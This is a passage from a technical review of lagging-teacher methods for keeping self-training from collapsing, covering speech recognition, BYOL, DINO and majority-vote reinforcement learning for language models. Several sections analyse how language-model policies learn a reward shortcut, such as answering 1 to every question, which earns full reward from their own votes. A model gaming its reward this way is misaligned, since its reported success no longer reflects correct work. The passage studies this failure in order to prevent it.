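Manohar and colleagues tested stability more directly. They used true labels to build a starting model and to fine-tune at the end, but the long stage in between used only unlabelled audio. They varied the decay and the number of steps between teacher updates, using 75,000 hours of UK English video. The average ages in the table follow from those settings.

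| Teacher | Average age (steps) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.9, updated every step | 9 | Diverged almost immediately |
| Replaced every 100 steps | 50 | Diverged soon after its labels came into use |
| Replaced every 1,000 steps | 500 | Diverged after about 1 million hours of audio |
| α = 0.999, updated every step | 999 | Diverged |
| α = 0.75, updated every 1,000 steps | 3,500 | Stable |
| α = 0.99975, updated every step | 3,999 | Stable |
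| Replaced every 10,000 steps | 5,000 | Stable, but slower to improve |
| α = 0.9999, updated every step | 9,999 | Stable |

Every teacher with an average age below 1,000 steps failed, and every teacher above 3,400 steps was stable. This was true of both moving averages and refreshed copies. But in the chemistry experiment by Guo and colleagues, two teachers of nearly the same age behaved differently.

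The run that replaced its teacher every 1,000 steps is a clear case of lag postponing a collapse. At 17.1 hours of audio per step, it lasted about 58,000 steps before it diverged. With α = 0.99975, training was still stable after 2 million hours of audio, about 33 half-lives after the teacher began to supply labels. This is hard to explain if lag only delays collapse by a half-life or two. However, the learning rate was falling towards zero during these runs, which would also have slowed any drift.

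### A cache of labels of different ages

Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *SlimIPL*, obtained a lag without keeping a second set of weights. Their method, slimIPL, works as follows.

1. The model trains on true labels alone.
2. It transcribes C batches of unlabelled audio, and the transcripts go into a cache.
3. Each training step on unlabelled audio uses a random batch from the cache. With probability p, a new batch, transcribed by the current model, takes its place in the cache.
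4. Steps on true labels alternate with these steps in a fixed ratio.

At each unlabelled step, each batch in the cache has a p/C chance of being replaced. Once the cache has been running for a while, the expected share of its labels that are j steps old is (p/C)(1 − p/C)^j. A moving average with decay α = 1 − p/C gives the weights from j steps ago the same share. With C = 1,000 and p = 0.1, α is 0.9999. Manohar and colleagues compared these two settings on audiobooks. On the harder test set, the word error rate was 9.9% with the cache and 10.1% with the moving average.

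Each label in the cache comes from a single past version of the model, so the cache doesn't smooth individual labels. It still limits the effect of a brief disturbance, because with these settings ten bad steps would replace about one in a thousand of the cached batches. It also saves the memory that a second model needs, as *Continuous Pseudo-Labeling from the Start* (2022) points out. That paper adjusts the replacement rate during training according to how the pseudo-labels change.

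### What the true labels contribute

The amount of labelled audio decided whether slimIPL's researchers needed lag at all. They compared three sources of pseudo-labels, with these word error rates on the harder validation set:

| Source of pseudo-labels | 10 hours of true labels | 100 hours of true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Current model, no lag | Diverged | 7.5% |
| Moving average, α = 0.999 | 15.0% | 7.9% |
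| Cache | 14.0% | 7.5% |

With 100 hours, lag brought no clear benefit. Training could also recover from a bad start with the larger set. A model whose word error rate was 80% when it began learning from its own transcripts still reached 7.8%. With 10 hours, a model that began at 91% only reached 56.8%, while one that began at 60% reached 14.0%.

The supplied labels can be few, and some can be wrong, as long as they favor the correct class overall. Laine and Aila replaced some of the SVHN labels with random ones. Temporal Ensembling lost almost no accuracy when half the labels were random, and it stayed above 90% when 80% were. In the 80% case, about 28% of the images of a given digit still have the right label, and about 8% have each of the wrong ones. Laine and Aila suggest that the consistency loss groups similar images into clusters, and that the surplus of correct labels then ties each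 cluster to the right class. Correct labels can outweigh these random errors more easily than the shared errors of a collapsing model.

A small labelled set may not be enough to keep training stable on a large unlabelled one. Manohar and colleagues made 10% of the data in each epoch labelled, but this did not improve stability. They suspect that this was partly because they had only 1 to 10 hours of labelled audio. Higuchi and colleagues had 100 hours, but without a lagging teacher they still saw collapses, especially when the labelled and unlabelled audio came from different sources. If the labelled audio is from audiobooks and the unlabelled audio is from TED talks, a network that can tell them apart could keep transcribing the audiobooks correctly while outputting blanks for the talks, and its loss on the labelled data would stay low.

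Sometimes true labels are used only to train the starting model. Higuchi and colleagues also tested this case, starting from the audiobook model and training on TED talks without any labelled audio. The method still worked, but the results depended more on the decay. Choosing the decay well required a validation set with correct transcripts, which a system with no true labels would not have.

Even with 300 hours of transcribed telephone calls and a cache, slimIPL's training could drift slowly. Some unlabelled recordings contained only silence, for which an empty transcript is correct. Late in the run, the model produced empty transcripts more and more often, and training began to diverge. Removing the recordings with empty transcripts solved the problem. The shortcut in the mathematics experiments, always answering 1, was also correct for a few problems.

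## BYOL and DINO: lagging teachers with no labels

The speech systems all used correct transcripts at some stage, if only to train the starting model. BYOL and DINO learn image representations from random starting weights, without labels. Both take their targets from a moving average of the student's weights, so they more closely test what lag can do without true labels. They also contain other safeguards against collapse, so the most useful evidence comes from experiments that removed the lag and the safeguards separately.

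Each method trains a network to turn an image into a representation, which is a list of numbers that a simpler program can use to tell, for example, what the image shows. Collapse here means that every image gets the same list.

### How BYOL works

In *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) trained BYOL on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, without using the class labels.

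1. A program makes two views of each image by randomly cropping, flipping, recolouring and blurring it.
2. The student processes one view in three stages. An encoder produces the representation, a projector reduces it to 256 numbers, and a predictor turns those into a guess at the teacher's output for the other view.
3. The teacher processes the other view with its own encoder and projector. It uses no predictor.
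4. The loss is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the student's guess and the teacher's output. It is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. The views then swap roles, and the two losses add up.
5. The optimiser changes only the student's weights and treats the teacher's output as a constant. This rule is the stop-gradient. The teacher then moves towards the student by a moving average.

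To test the encoder, the researchers froze it and trained a linear classifier on its representations, this time with labels. The classifier got 74.3% of test images right, compared with 76.5% for the same type of network trained with labels throughout. Random guessing would score 0.1%.

As in Mean Teacher, a constant output makes this loss zero, but BYOL has no classification loss to penalise it.

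The idea for BYOL came from an experiment with a fixed teacher. Representations from a network with random weights scored 1.4%, but a student that learned to predict that network's outputs scored 18.8%. Since the student did better than its teacher, using it as the next teacher might bring further gains. BYOL does this gradually, moving the teacher's weights slightly toward the student's at every training step.

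### How fast BYOL's teacher moves

The decay rises during training according to a cosine schedule:

α(k) = 1 − (1 − α₀)(cos(πk/K) + 1)/2

Here k is the current step, K is the total number of steps (about 313,000) and α₀ is the starting decay, 0.996. The cosine falls from 1 to −1, so α rises from 0.996 to 1. The teacher's lag behind a steadily moving student grows from 249 steps at the start to 499 halfway through and about 10,200 when 90% of the run is over. The teacher stops moving at the end, when α reaches 1. Co-rewarding-II uses the same type of schedule for language models.

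The teacher goes through about 900 half-lives over the full run, more than 80% of them in the first half of training. Like Higuchi and colleagues' speech runs, this run was long enough for a collapse delayed by only a few half-lives to appear.

Grill and colleagues also compared starting values of the decay α in shorter runs of 300 epochs. In the three middle rows, α still rose to 1 by the end of training.

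| Starting decay | Lag at the start (steps) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed random teacher) | – | 18.8% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 69.8% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 72.5% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 68.4% |
| 0 throughout (no lag) | 0 | 0.3% |

In another comparison, the paper gives 5.5% for the last setting, which is still a failure. The fixed teacher was stable, but the student learned little from it. Between these extremes, a hundredfold change in the starting lag changed the result by only about four points. Manohar and colleagues' speech recogniser, which diverged at 0.9, was far more sensitive.

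### Centering and sharpening in DINO

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which has no predictor. The teacher receives two large crops of an image, while the student receives these and several small ones. Each network scores every category in a long list of categories with no preset meaning, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of a category with score s is proportional to e^(s/t), where the temperature t controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest score. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, even when the student receives a small crop and the teacher receives most of the image.

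This system can collapse in two ways, and DINO has a correction for each. The system can give nearly all the probability to the same category for every image, or it can always spread the probability equally across all categories.

Centering subtracts from the teacher's scores a running average of its scores over recent batches:

c ← m c + (1 − m) × (average teacher scores in the batch)

If the teacher gives one category a score of 5 for every image, that category's average approaches 5, and subtracting it removes the advantage, leaving only differences between images. On its own, however, centering pushes the system towards equal probabilities for all categories.

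Sharpening has the opposite effect, because it gives the teacher a lower temperature than the student. If two categories have scores that differ by 0.1, the student's temperature of 0.1 gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%, while the teacher's initial temperature of 0.04 gives 92% and 8%. When Caron and colleagues removed either correction, training collapsed in the way that correction counteracts. They had kept the moving-average teacher, so its lag alone did not prevent collapse in DINO.

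They also tried different teachers while keeping both corrections. The accuracies below come from a nearest-neighbour test, which classifies an image by the labels of the training images with the most similar representations.

| Teacher | Accuracy after 300 epochs |
|---|---|
| Current student | 0.1% |
| Student from the previous step | 0.1% |
| Student from the previous epoch | 66.6% |
| Moving average, α rising from 0.996 to 1 | 72.8% |

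A lag of one step made no difference, but refreshing the teacher once per epoch, or about every 1,250 steps, was enough for useful training. This system needed a substantial lag, which worked only together with centering and sharpening.

The moving average probably also helped by smoothing. The moving-average teacher was more accurate than the student throughout training, but Caron and colleagues did not see this advantage with the teacher from the previous epoch. The two teachers also differed in age, so the six-point gap between them can't be attributed to smoothing alone.

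A stronger correction can make a lagging teacher unnecessary. SwAV, an earlier method, spreads each batch of images evenly over a set of clusters, so they can't all land in the same one. It reached 64.7% accuracy without a lagging teacher in Caron and colleagues' comparison. With the same balancing procedure added, DINO reached 72.2%, little different from its accuracy without it.

### Training without lag

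BYOL, too, can work without the lag if the predictor learns faster than the rest of the student. With α set to 0, Grill and colleagues found that doubling the predictor's learning rate raised accuracy from 5.5% to 62.8%, and multiplying it by ten raised accuracy to 66.6%. Speeding up the projector as well removed most of the benefit in some settings. For example, accuracy was 20.5% with both at five times the normal rate. The predictor seems to need to adapt faster than the layers that feed it.

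To explain why the student doesn't learn to give the same output for every image, *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* considers a predictor that always makes the best possible prediction. If the student's output were the same for every image, the best prediction would be the teacher's average output, and the error would be the full variance of the teacher's outputs. Any information the student keeps about the image can reduce this error, so training favors keeping it. A slowly moving teacher may help by giving the predictor time to stay near its optimum.

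SimSiam works without lag even when its predictor uses the normal learning rate. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, used one network for both views and kept BYOL's predictor and stop-gradient. After 100 epochs, the linear classifier reached 67.7% accuracy. Removing either the predictor or the stop-gradient reduced this to 0.1%. Without the stop-gradient, the loss quickly reached its minimum and the outputs no longer varied between images. It isn't clear why BYOL needed a faster predictor and SimSiam did not, but the two setups differed in batch size and optimiser.

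Chen and He note that a run whose loss diverges can also score 0.1%, so accuracy alone does not identify a collapse, and the outputs are important evidence. Caron and colleagues say their two failed teachers did not converge, so those failures may not have been collapses in the strict sense.

Although SimSiam does not need lag, some lag helped it. In one variant, Chen and He calculated the targets for the next 10 steps, 100 steps or whole epoch in advance. All three versions worked, and the 10-step and 100-step versions were more accurate than the original. The advantage of a moving-average teacher also grew with the length of training when they compared SimSiam with their own version of BYOL:

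| Epochs | SimSiam, no lag | BYOL, moving average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68.1% | 66.5% |
| 200 | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| 400 | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| 800 | 71.3% | 74.3% |

BYOL used much larger batches, so lag may not account for the whole difference. But SimSiam was still improving after 800 epochs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that lag is what prevents collapse.

SimCLR provides a cleaner test because it avoids collapse by pushing the representations of different images apart. Grill and colleagues found that adding a stop-gradient alone changed its accuracy from 69.4% to 69.2%, while a moving-average teacher raised it to 70.7%. Here lag and smoothing improved the targets in a system that was already stable. *LeJEPA* (2025) reports a similar result for a method with a loss term designed to rule out collapse. The method worked without a predictor or a teacher, and adding a teacher slightly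 improved vision transformers.

### Why the predictor matters more than the lag

A linear model that Tian and colleagues analysed shows how a predictor can prevent collapse. In its simplest form, each image is one number with variance 1, and each view adds independent noise with variance σ². The student multiplies its view by w, the predictor multiplies the result by p, and the teacher multiplies the other view by a. Training then changes w in proportion to

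p [a − (1 + σ²) p w]

Without a predictor, p is 1, and the student's error is smallest when w = a/(1 + σ²). If σ² is 0.25, this is 0.8a. It is smaller than a because the student's view is noisy, so an output closer to the average has a smaller error. The teacher then moves towards this smaller value, which lowers the best w for the student again. Both w and a shrink towards 0, where every image gets the same output.

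Lag slows the shrinkage without stopping it. With no predictor and a student step size of 0.01, the model's equations give these times for w to halve:

| α | Steps for w to halve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 277 |
| 0.996 | about 1,100 |
| 0.999 | about 3,700 |
| 0.9999 | about 35,000 |
| 1 | w stops shrinking at 80% of the teacher's value |

A predictor with p = 0.8 keeps w from shrinking, because the expression in brackets is then 0 when the teacher equals the student. The predictor makes the more cautious guess, so the student can keep its information, with or without lag. If the predictor adapts too slowly and p stays above 0.8, w still shrinks, which fits BYOL's failure at the normal learning rate without lag.

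The model also fits another of BYOL's results. Without its predictor, BYOL scored 0.2% even with a moving-average teacher. This version of BYOL is close to Mean Teacher without a classification loss.

An experiment by Chen and He complicates this account. They removed SimSiam's predictor and trained the network to match a moving average of its past outputs for each image, with a decay of 0.8. Accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 0.1% without the moving average. They attribute the improvement to averaging over many views of the same image, which would partly replace the predictor. But the targets were also several epochs old, and the experiment did not separate the effect of age from that of averaging.

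In Tian and colleagues' own tests, the value of lag depended heavily on the type of predictor. They trained BYOL for 100 epochs on STL-10, a smaller image collection:

| Predictor | Moving-average teacher | No lag |
|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | 74.5% | 72.9% |
| One linear layer, forced to be symmetric | 75.1% | 36.6% |
| Two layers | 78.9% | 66.0% |

A symmetric predictor gives the connection from input i to output j the same weight as the one from input j to output i. A model with this predictor and no lag could still reach 71.1% if weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero, applied only to the predictor. The collapse-like result in the second row therefore depended on a combination of settings.

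Weight decay also explains why a very slow teacher can trap features near zero. It makes zero an attracting state, so a feature must start above a threshold to survive. With a weight-decay strength of 0.04 and σ² = 0.25, the model's threshold for the predictor's weight is 0.042 when teacher and student are equal. If the teacher lags so that its weight is only half the student's, the threshold rises to 0.11, and features below it decay to zero.

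*How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) offers an explanation closer to DINO's centering. It finds that the predictor and stop-gradient together counteract the part of the output that all images share. Moving the stop-gradient to the other side of the loss reverses the effect and causes collapse.

Ponce and colleagues proved that in linear networks, simply minimising the loss, with neither a stop-gradient nor a moving average, always leads to collapse. With either procedure, solutions that have not collapsed are generally stable, so training that starts close enough to one will return to it. This does not guarantee that large networks behave the same way. In the researchers' video experiments, neither procedure appeared to converge within 300,000 steps.

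A moving-average teacher can also fail to preserve part of a representation over a long training run. According to *ASMIL* (2026), *DINOv3*, a successor to DINO, studied how the features of individual image patches drift or collapse in such runs. It added a loss term that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in the teacher's output.

### From images to voted answers

Both extremes also do poorly in other kinds of training. In *PE-OPSD* (2026), a frozen teacher limited how much an image generator improved, and a decay of 0.9 badly damaged the images. A decay of 0.999 worked best among the tested settings. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes the same pattern in a language model. A frozen teacher was stable but less effective, the student diverged when it was its own teacher, and a moving average did best. The image generator result is weak evidence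 about longer runs, because training lasted only 500 steps and the starting weights still made up 61% of the best teacher at the end.

Majority-vote training has something like a stop-gradient, because it uses the winning answer as a fixed label and does not adjust the vote to make the student's task easier. But it has no centering and no predictor between the student's answer and the reward. BYOL without its predictor is therefore a closer comparison than full BYOL, and that version collapsed even though its teacher lagged behind the student.

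The comparison is still loose. BYOL's student starts with random weights, while a language model usually starts with some ability to solve the problems, so a fixed copy of it can be a much better teacher than BYOL's fixed random network. Collapse also happens differently, since noise shrinks the linear model's outputs, while a vote strengthens whichever answer is already ahead.

The methods differ more basically in what makes a target good. BYOL's teacher can represent an image with any code that preserves useful information, because the classifier learns afterwards which codes belong to which classes. DINO's categories likewise have no correct names, but a voted answer has to be right. If a language model consistently answers 15 to a question whose answer is 12, the label is wrong even if the model gives different answers to other questions.

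This limits what a counterpart to centering could do. A reward could give less credit to answers that win the vote on many unrelated questions, which would discourage a policy from always answering 1. But it would also penalise the questions for which 1 is correct, and it would miss wrong answers that are specific to one question. Chen and He could detect a constant representation without labels by measuring how much the outputs varied between images. A similar check on answers would also miss those errors, because varied answers can all be wrong.

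Image augmentations provide information that repeated votes do not, because agreement between cropped or recoloured views encourages the network to ignore irrelevant details. When BYOL used only random crops, its accuracy fell from 72.5% to 59.4%. In SRT, all rollouts for a question start from the same text, so a misleading phrase can push them all towards the same mistake. Grill and colleagues acknowledge that applying BYOL to text would require suitable augmentations, which could take considerable work to design.

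## Labels from a fixed or periodically refreshed copy

Unlike BYOL's random network, a fixed copy of a pretrained language model can supply useful labels from the start. The copy doesn't have to stay in memory during training, because its majority-vote answer to every question can be computed beforehand and stored for the training program to look up.

### Labels stored before training

Shafayat and colleagues sampled solutions from the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B model, stored the majority answer to each question, and used the stored answers as labels for reinforcement learning. The reward rule and the RLOO update were the same as in SRT.

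Training with stored labels was much more stable than with online labels, and accuracy was comparable to SRT's. The researchers compared learning curves for only one model and concluded that updating the labels during training may bring little benefit and can add instability. If "comparable" refers to SRT's peak, accuracy with stored labels was still about a quarter lower than with true answers.

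They don't seem to regard stored labels as a complete solution. In their conclusion, they list early stopping and easier questions as remedies, but not stored labels, and in the revised abstract they call for research on how to prolong self-improvement.

The timing of SRT's collapse helps explain why stored labels were more stable. At 16 questions per step, one pass through DAPO takes about 1,087 steps. SRT's accuracy began to fall after 400 to 600 steps, before any question was repeated, so repeated votes on the same question cannot have caused the fall. Instead, each new question was labeled by a policy already changed by training on other questions. With stored labels, a question that comes up at step 1,000 still has the base model's label.

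Labeling the problems in advance requires one extra round of voting. SRT avoids this by taking its votes from the rollouts it already generates for training. Sampling 32 solutions to each of DAPO's 17,398 problems would produce about 557,000 solutions, as many as one epoch of training uses.

### What the wrong labels reward

Suppose 60 of 100 stored labels are correct, and two of those 60 are the answer 1. The table compares three policies on these questions.

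| Policy | True accuracy | Reward from its own votes | Reward from stored labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers every question correctly | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Reproduces every stored label | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers 1 to everything | 2% | 100% | 2% |

With online labelling, all three policies earn the maximum reward. With stored labels, a policy that always gives the same answer earns almost no reward, but one that repeats the base model's 40 mistakes earns more than one that makes no mistakes.

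On each of those 40 questions, training rewards rollouts that repeat the mistake. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proposition that training on majority-vote rewards drives the probability of the policy's leading answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong. A similar argument applies to a stored label. If the policy gives the stored answer with probability p, its expected reward on the question is also p. When the probabilities come from a softmax, raising the score of the stored answer increases p at a rate of p(1 − p). This rate is positive for any p between 0 and 1, so training on that question alone always makes the stored answer more likely.

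Training on the other questions can push the opposite way. Suppose the stored label is 12, the correct answer is 15, and the policy has learned a method from other questions that gives 15 in six of eight rollouts and 12 in the other two. RLOO still gives each rollout with 12 an advantage of +0.86 and each rollout with 15 an advantage of −0.29. Online labelling would use 15 as the label, which would change the advantages to −0.86 for 12 and +0.29 for 15.

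A wrong label does the most harm while the policy is still undecided, and loses most of its influence once the policy has clearly moved away from it. If p is the policy's probability of giving the stored answer, the rate p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is one half, but only about 0.01 when p is 1%. At 1%, a set of 32 rollouts has a 28% chance of including the stored answer. If none matches, every rollout gets a reward of 0 and the question has no effect on the update.

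Correct labels lose their influence in the same way. If a policy already answers 1 to every question, nearly all its rollouts on the other 98 questions receive a reward of 0, so it learns almost nothing from stored labels. Stored labels may therefore not help a policy recover once it has collapsed, although they do remove the reward for collapsing.

The harm done by 40 wrong labels also depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning tolerates a moderate share of wrong labels for some combinations of model and subject. Replacing all the true answers with online majority votes was less successful. Only a model specialised in mathematics improved, while Qwen2.5-3B improved temporarily on science questions and then collapsed after 500 steps. Its policy had converged towards a single output, so this failure does not show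 how the same model would perform with a fixed set of wrong labels.

A fixed copy can also be used to select the training problems. Shafayat and colleagues selected the easiest third of DAPO either by how often the base model gave its majority answer, which requires no true answers, or by how often it was correct. Training did not collapse on either set. In the run on problems selected by correctness, the pseudo-reward quickly approached 1 and then settled around 0.9. The researchers suggest that this left too little learning signal for the policy to learn the shortcut in the time available, and say that collapse could still occur with longer training.

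Online labels may also become fixed even if no one stores them. When Shafayat and colleagues trained directly on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy did not collapse. They suspect that the model soon settled on one answer to each problem, which made the rewards identical and stopped the updates. A large dataset keeps supplying new questions on which the policy has not settled, so training continues to push it toward a shortcut shared across questions.

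### Refreshing the labels in rounds

A system can use the policy's improvements by taking new votes from the trained policy and starting another round. *RoiRL* describes such a method as an alternative to TTRL that needs less compute. It trains the model to make its own solutions more or less likely according to their weights, and does not need to keep a separate reference model in memory.

In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used model-generated questions as well as model-generated labels. Two copies of a base model, the challenger and the solver, take turns training. The challenger writes the questions and gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers match the majority answer. The solver's majority answers then become the labels for its own next round of training. The method therefore deliberately favors questions with weak majorities, which give the least reliable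 labels.

Label accuracy, measured against GPT-4o's answers, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. The average mathematics score of Qwen3-8B-Base still rose from 49.2 to 53.4 in the first round, then to 53.8 in the second and 54.7 in the third. The challenger's questions also became harder, so the fall in label accuracy does not prove that the solver was accumulating errors.

The two-answer model separates these effects by keeping the question the same. If a fixed teacher is wrong with probability q, the student's probability of being wrong settles at V(q), the probability that the wrong answer wins a vote of seven. If that student then becomes the teacher, the next student's settles at V(V(q)), and so on.

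| Completed rounds | Error if the first teacher is wrong 45% of the time | Error if it is wrong 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 55% |
| 1 | 39% | 61% |
| 2 | 27% | 73% |
| 3 | 9% | 91% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

A wrong answer that wins the vote in one round starts the next with more support, which makes it harder to filter out. A rule that accepts only large majorities might reject the answer in the first round and accept it in the third.

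Image classifiers show a milder version of the problem. In Noisy Student, a semi-supervised method, a teacher labels images for a student, which becomes the next teacher. The method tends to stop improving after a few rounds, which Radhakrishnan (2024), in *Design Choices for Enhancing Noisy Student Self Training*, attributes to students overfitting their teachers' wrong labels. The students also had some true labels, which may be why performance usually plateaus rather than collapses.

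### How often to refresh

In the two-answer model, the number of refreshes matters more than the number of training steps, as long as the student has time to settle between refreshes. A small distance from one half grows by a factor of 2.19 per round. With a refresh every N steps, the distance grows by a factor of e in about 1.28N steps.

For an interval of 199 steps, the growth time is 254 steps. A moving-average teacher with α = 0.99 has the same average age, but its growth time is only 101 steps. The moving average starts feeding the student's wider lead back into the labels immediately, while the refreshed copy does so only at the end of the round. In this calculation, the refreshed teacher therefore slows a steady drift more than a moving average of the same average age.

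A temporary disturbance has the opposite effect if it comes just before a refresh. In the earlier example, a bad update raised the student's error from 45% to 65%. If a refresh follows immediately, the new teacher is also wrong 65% of the time, and the wrong answer wins most votes. With a moving average at α = 0.99, the teacher's error rises by only 0.2 percentage points in that step. This may have happened with the refresh in Guo and colleagues' chemistry run, which copied an unusually uncertain student shortly before accuracy fell to zero.

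No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary only the refresh interval when training a language model on majority-vote labels. The closest comparison is the speech experiment by Manohar and colleagues, in which training failed with intervals of 100 and 1,000 steps but was stable with 10,000. Those step counts don't transfer directly, because speech training uses different data, losses and learning rates.

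Run length would be critical in such a study. SRT's collapse was complete after 1,200 steps. A run of that length with a refresh every 1,000 steps would include only one refresh, so it would mostly test a fixed teacher. Four refreshes would take more than 4,000 steps, and the runs with shorter intervals would need to be just as long for comparison.

### Remembering labels instead of weights

A system can also keep the old labels and combine them with new votes. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains generative reward models this way. These models compare two responses to a request, write a critique and choose the better response. Other language models can then train on these judgements.

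Each time an example comes up, the model judges it eight times. A vote for the second response counts as +1 and a vote for the first as −1. The training label is

label = sign(c + m)

where c is the average of the current votes and m the average of the labels that the example received earlier. The label is +1 if the sum is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if the two parts cancel. A judgement earns +1 for matching the label and −1 for contradicting it, and a label of 0 gives no reward.

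For example, if three of eight votes favour the second response, c is −0.25. If the two earlier labels were +1 and 0, m is 0.5. The sum c + m is +0.25, so the second response remains preferred even though most current votes are against it.

Like Temporal Ensembling, this method keeps an average for each example, but it stores final labels rather than probabilities, so a vote of five to three is recorded the same way as a vote of eight to zero. If the first label is +1, the average m is 1, and even eight votes against that label only reduce the next label to 0. On the following pass, at least seven of the eight votes must oppose the first label to reverse it. Storing the average vote instead would make labels from close votes easier to correct. After a first vote of five to three, m would be 0.25, and a vote of six to two the other way would reverse the label immediately.

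Liang and colleagues expect the influence of noisy early labels to fade as more labels accumulate. They trained for only four epochs, so the rule had few chances to correct a wrong first label.

The memory also gives limited protection against collapse, since it would delay the reward for a complete collapse by only one pass through the data. Suppose a policy begins to choose the first response every time, so c is −1 on every example. Where all the earlier labels were +1, m is 1 and the new label is 0, so the constant choice gets no reward. But that 0 enters the memory and brings m below 1, so at the next pass c + m is negative and the constant choice gets the full reward. This happens however many earlier labels there are, because the current votes have as much weight as the whole memory.

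The method improved the models in experiments. Liang and colleagues trained them on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, and tested them on five sets of comparisons. Some versions added a reward of 0.1 for critiques that matched the label and resembled the model's other critiques in meaning. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-8B, which scored 70.9% before training.

| Source of labels | Without critique reward | With critique reward |
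|---|---|---|
| Current votes | 71.7% | 70.4% |
| Memory only | – | 72.3% |
| Current votes and memory | 72.2% | 73.5% |
| Human labels | 72.5% | – |

The memory-only row is effectively another stored-label experiment, because without current votes the rule as written keeps each example's first label permanently. These fixed labels did better than online votes by 1.9 points, and combining the two added another 1.2. This ordering fits the tradeoff between stability and staleness, since the combination still uses past labels but allows some correction.

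The size of the benefit is less certain. Adding memory to the current votes raised the score by 3.1 points with the critique reward, but by only 0.5 without that reward. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the gain without the critique reward was 0.8. The memory may help more when another reward also encourages the model to agree with itself, but differences this small could also come from variation between runs.

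Label accuracy rose from 80.3% at the start to 91.5% after 320 steps. Liang and colleagues attribute the increase to combining current votes with memory. But at 64 examples per step, the run was still in its second pass through the data, so each example had at most one or two earlier labels. Most of the increase probably came from better current votes, or from doubtful examples that received a label of 0.

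The remaining wrong labels did little measurable damage. Removing them and retraining changed the average score from 73.5% to 73.3%. Roughly one label in ten was wrong in this set, so the result may not hold for a set with four in ten wrong.

The model also showed no sign of having learned to choose a response by its position. On one test, a comparison counted as correct only if the model chose the right response in both orders, so a model that always chose the first would score zero. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 69.7% to 74.2% after training with ConsistRM, compared with 71.4% after training with human labels instead.

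Liang and colleagues used human labels to select the training data, though not to compute the rewards. Before training, they removed every example on which all eight of the model's judgements agreed with the human label, which left 12,098 examples for Qwen3-8B. Selecting data this way requires correct answers.

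## Co-rewarding-II: a moving-average teacher for mathematical reasoning

Each time a question comes up in training, Co-rewarding-II labels it by a vote among answers from a moving-average copy of the policy, so it stores no labels. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) proposed the method in *Co-rewarding* to remedy the collapse of majority-vote training. Their experiments compare a moving teacher, a fixed teacher and online labels on the same questions, without using true answers in the rewards.

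### How the teacher labels a question

Each training step uses a batch of 128 questions and works as follows.

1. The student writes eight rollouts for each question.
2. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.
3. The teacher writes eight rollouts of its own for each question, and their majority vote is the pseudo-label.
4. GRPO updates the student, with a reward of 1 for each student rollout that matches this label and 0 for the rest.

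The teacher's rollouts serve only for the vote, and the student never trains on their text.

Suppose the student has begun to drift towards the answer 1. On the earlier question, six of its eight rollouts now give 1 and two give 12, while most of the teacher's rollouts still give 12. With online labelling, the label would be 1, and each rollout with that answer would get an advantage of +0.58. With the teacher's label of 12, those six rollouts get −0.58 each and the other two get +1.73 each, so the update weakens the shortcut instead of strengthening it. If all eight student rollouts gave 1, however, the question would have no effect.

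The main extra computation is generating the teacher's solutions. Each step produces 2,048 solutions instead of 1,024, although only the student's half goes through the compute-heavy calculation of weight changes. Over 330 steps, the teacher generates about 338,000 solutions. A fixed teacher would need only about 113,000, because it could generate solutions once for each of the 14,109 questions in the larger training set and store the voted answers.

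The teacher's extra rollouts also affect the comparison with online labelling, which takes its votes from the eight rollouts the student already generates. A baseline with the same total number of rollouts could have used 16 per question. That would have made its early labels somewhat more reliable but would not have removed the feedback loop.

### The reference model moves too

The teacher needs little extra memory because GRPO often keeps a second copy of the model anyway. This copy, the reference model, normally stays frozen at the starting weights, and the KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from it. Zhang and colleagues use the reference model as the teacher, so its weights now change during training. A training run without the KL penalty would need extra memory for this copy.

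As a result, the penalty no longer ties the policy to its starting point. GRPO usually estimates the penalty for one token as ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.9, the starting model gave it 0.1 and the moving teacher gives it 0.5. The penalty is 1.31 with the starting model as the reference, but 0.14 with the teacher. If the teacher reaches 0.9 too, the penalty is zero.

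The change probably mattered little in these runs. The penalty's coefficient was 0.001, so even the larger value would contribute only about 0.001 to the objective, while advantages are typically around 1 in size. SRT used the same coefficient with a frozen reference model and still collapsed. The change could matter in a long run with a stronger penalty, because if the policy and teacher drifted together, the penalty would not pull them back toward their starting point.

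### What the decay schedule does

The decay rises during training, as in BYOL. Zhang and colleagues give its starting value as 0.99 and its final value as 0.9999, and print this formula for step k of K:

α(k) = 1 − (α_end − α_start)(1 + cos(πk/K))/2

As printed, the formula takes α from 0.9901 to 1, not from 0.99 to 0.9999. The cosine is 1 at the start, which makes α 1 − 0.0099, and −1 at the end, which makes α exactly 1, so the teacher stops moving. The usual cosine schedule, as coded in MMSelfSup, a software library for learning from unlabelled images, replaces the leading 1 with the final value and does run from 0.99 to 0.9999. The printed version looks like BYOL's formula, which is meant to end at 1, with only one of its two terms adapted.

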